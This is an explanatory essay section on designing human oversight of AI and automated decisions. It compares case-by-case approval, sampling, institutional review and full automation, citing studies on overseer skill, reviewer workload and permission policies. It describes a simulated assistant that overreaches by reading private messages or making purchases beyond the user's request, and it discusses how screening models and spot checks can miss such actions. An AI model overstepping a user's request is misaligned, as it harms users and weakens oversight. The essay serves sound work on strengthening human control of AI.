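Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules for people who check automated work. Staff would do a minimum amount of checking without the tool, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The amount of practice would depend on the share of errors they need to catch, not on a fixed number of hours. A hospital that requires a tool for every scan would have to add an exception to its rule for this practice. To protect patients, it could still run the tool during practice but show the findings only after the doctor had recorded her own.

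Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such measures are especially important for AI agents, because supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue, and preserving their skill in the underlying work. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test whether these measures work.

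### Alternatives to approving every case

All of these arrangements take time, which a reviewer who must approve everything may not have. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

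*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who must approve each action before it happens, from a person on the loop, who can correct a process that otherwise runs by itself. Instead of approving each case, the person on the loop can watch live or review cases afterward. These options differ in when the person acts and what they can still prevent.

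| Arrangement | What people do | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Decide on every output before it takes effect | Individual errors | Hurried or routine approval |
| Sampling | Examine some cases closely, often afterward | Repeated errors | Most individual errors go through |
| Institutional review | Decide whether and how to use the tool | Use of an unsuitable tool | Doesn't catch an error in a particular case |
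| Full automation | Set limits and monitor results | Mistaken overrides | No one checks a decision before it takes effect |

#### Fewer requests

One compromise is to ask for approval less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

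People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group decided on only ten actions, because an AI model had already approved eight harmless ones, and blocked 53.9%. A third group set standing rules in advance, such as always allowing purchases or never allowing deletions, and blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the third group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1).

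The standing rules did badly mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the experiment counted as overreach. Yan also recruited extra people only for the third group, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

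Screening by a model looks more promising, since it nearly halved the number of requests without a clear loss of protection. But the model had referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants. If it had wrongly approved one, nobody would have had a chance to block it. An employer who uses such a filter therefore needs to check some of the cases it approves.

#### Sampling

Sampling gives reviewers time to examine each decision properly, but it stops fewer errors before they do harm. Suppose a tool makes 1,800 decisions a week, 18 of them wrong, and a reviewer has 30 hours. She can spend one minute on each decision or ten minutes on each of 180. If she catches 40% of errors at one minute per decision, she stops about seven a week. If she catches 90% at ten minutes per decision, she stops fewer than two, because the sample contains only 1.8 errors on average.

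Sampling, however, gives a much more accurate picture of the tool's errors. After ten weeks she would have found about 16 errors in 1,800 decisions, which suggests an error rate of 0.9%, close to the true 1%, whereas hurried approval would suggest 0.4%. Longer reviews may also reveal subtle errors that she would miss in one minute, and correcting their cause could prevent many more. Sampling therefore suits reversible decisions, while individual approval makes more sense when a mistake is permanent. An organization can combine them by approving the riskiest cases individually and sampling the rest.

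Sampling can also become tedious and seem pointless. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before using it, and updated the assistant with it only once. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but no change to the interface could show them that their feedback mattered when it was hardly used. The study describes the tutors' experience but doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

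*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers who supervise coding agents described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. Such spot checks may miss errors in work that looks routine, so a random sample is a better guide to the overall error rate.

#### Institutional review

Green instead proposes moving the main decision from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would publish its case for doing so. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that tests support any human oversight it proposes. Those tests would start with ordinary people in a laboratory, then move to the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject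 the plan.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on what they want to use and discuss it at a public meeting before the City Council votes. This review makes leaders answer for their choice and can stop a facial recognition system before an officer has to judge its matches.

An elected council can decide whether a use is acceptable, but it may lack the expertise to judge an accuracy test. Its approval can also go out of date when the software changes. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring how people use the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The institution still needs someone to find individual errors.

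#### Full automation

Sometimes the best choice is to remove the person from individual decisions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. In such cases, if the tool alone would have done better, keeping a person in the loop makes decisions worse. However, most of the experiments in the largest synthesis the paper cites predate today's leading models, and results varied widely.

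Green would allow mainly automated decisions when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual discretion. He would have people decide alone when the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, and also in intermediate cases unless tests show that the algorithm helps them. By this standard, letting an autopilot carry out the maneuver a collision warning calls for is easier to defend than letting software set a prison sentence. The maneuver has one clear purpose and must be completed within seconds, while a sentence has to balance several aims.

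Full automation also needs a reliable way to discover mistakes. An airline can study the flight data after each maneuver. A court cannot count the people it jailed needlessly, whether software or a judge decided bail. But a judge can hear a defendant explain why he missed his last court date, and an appeal court can ask the judge why she didn't believe him.
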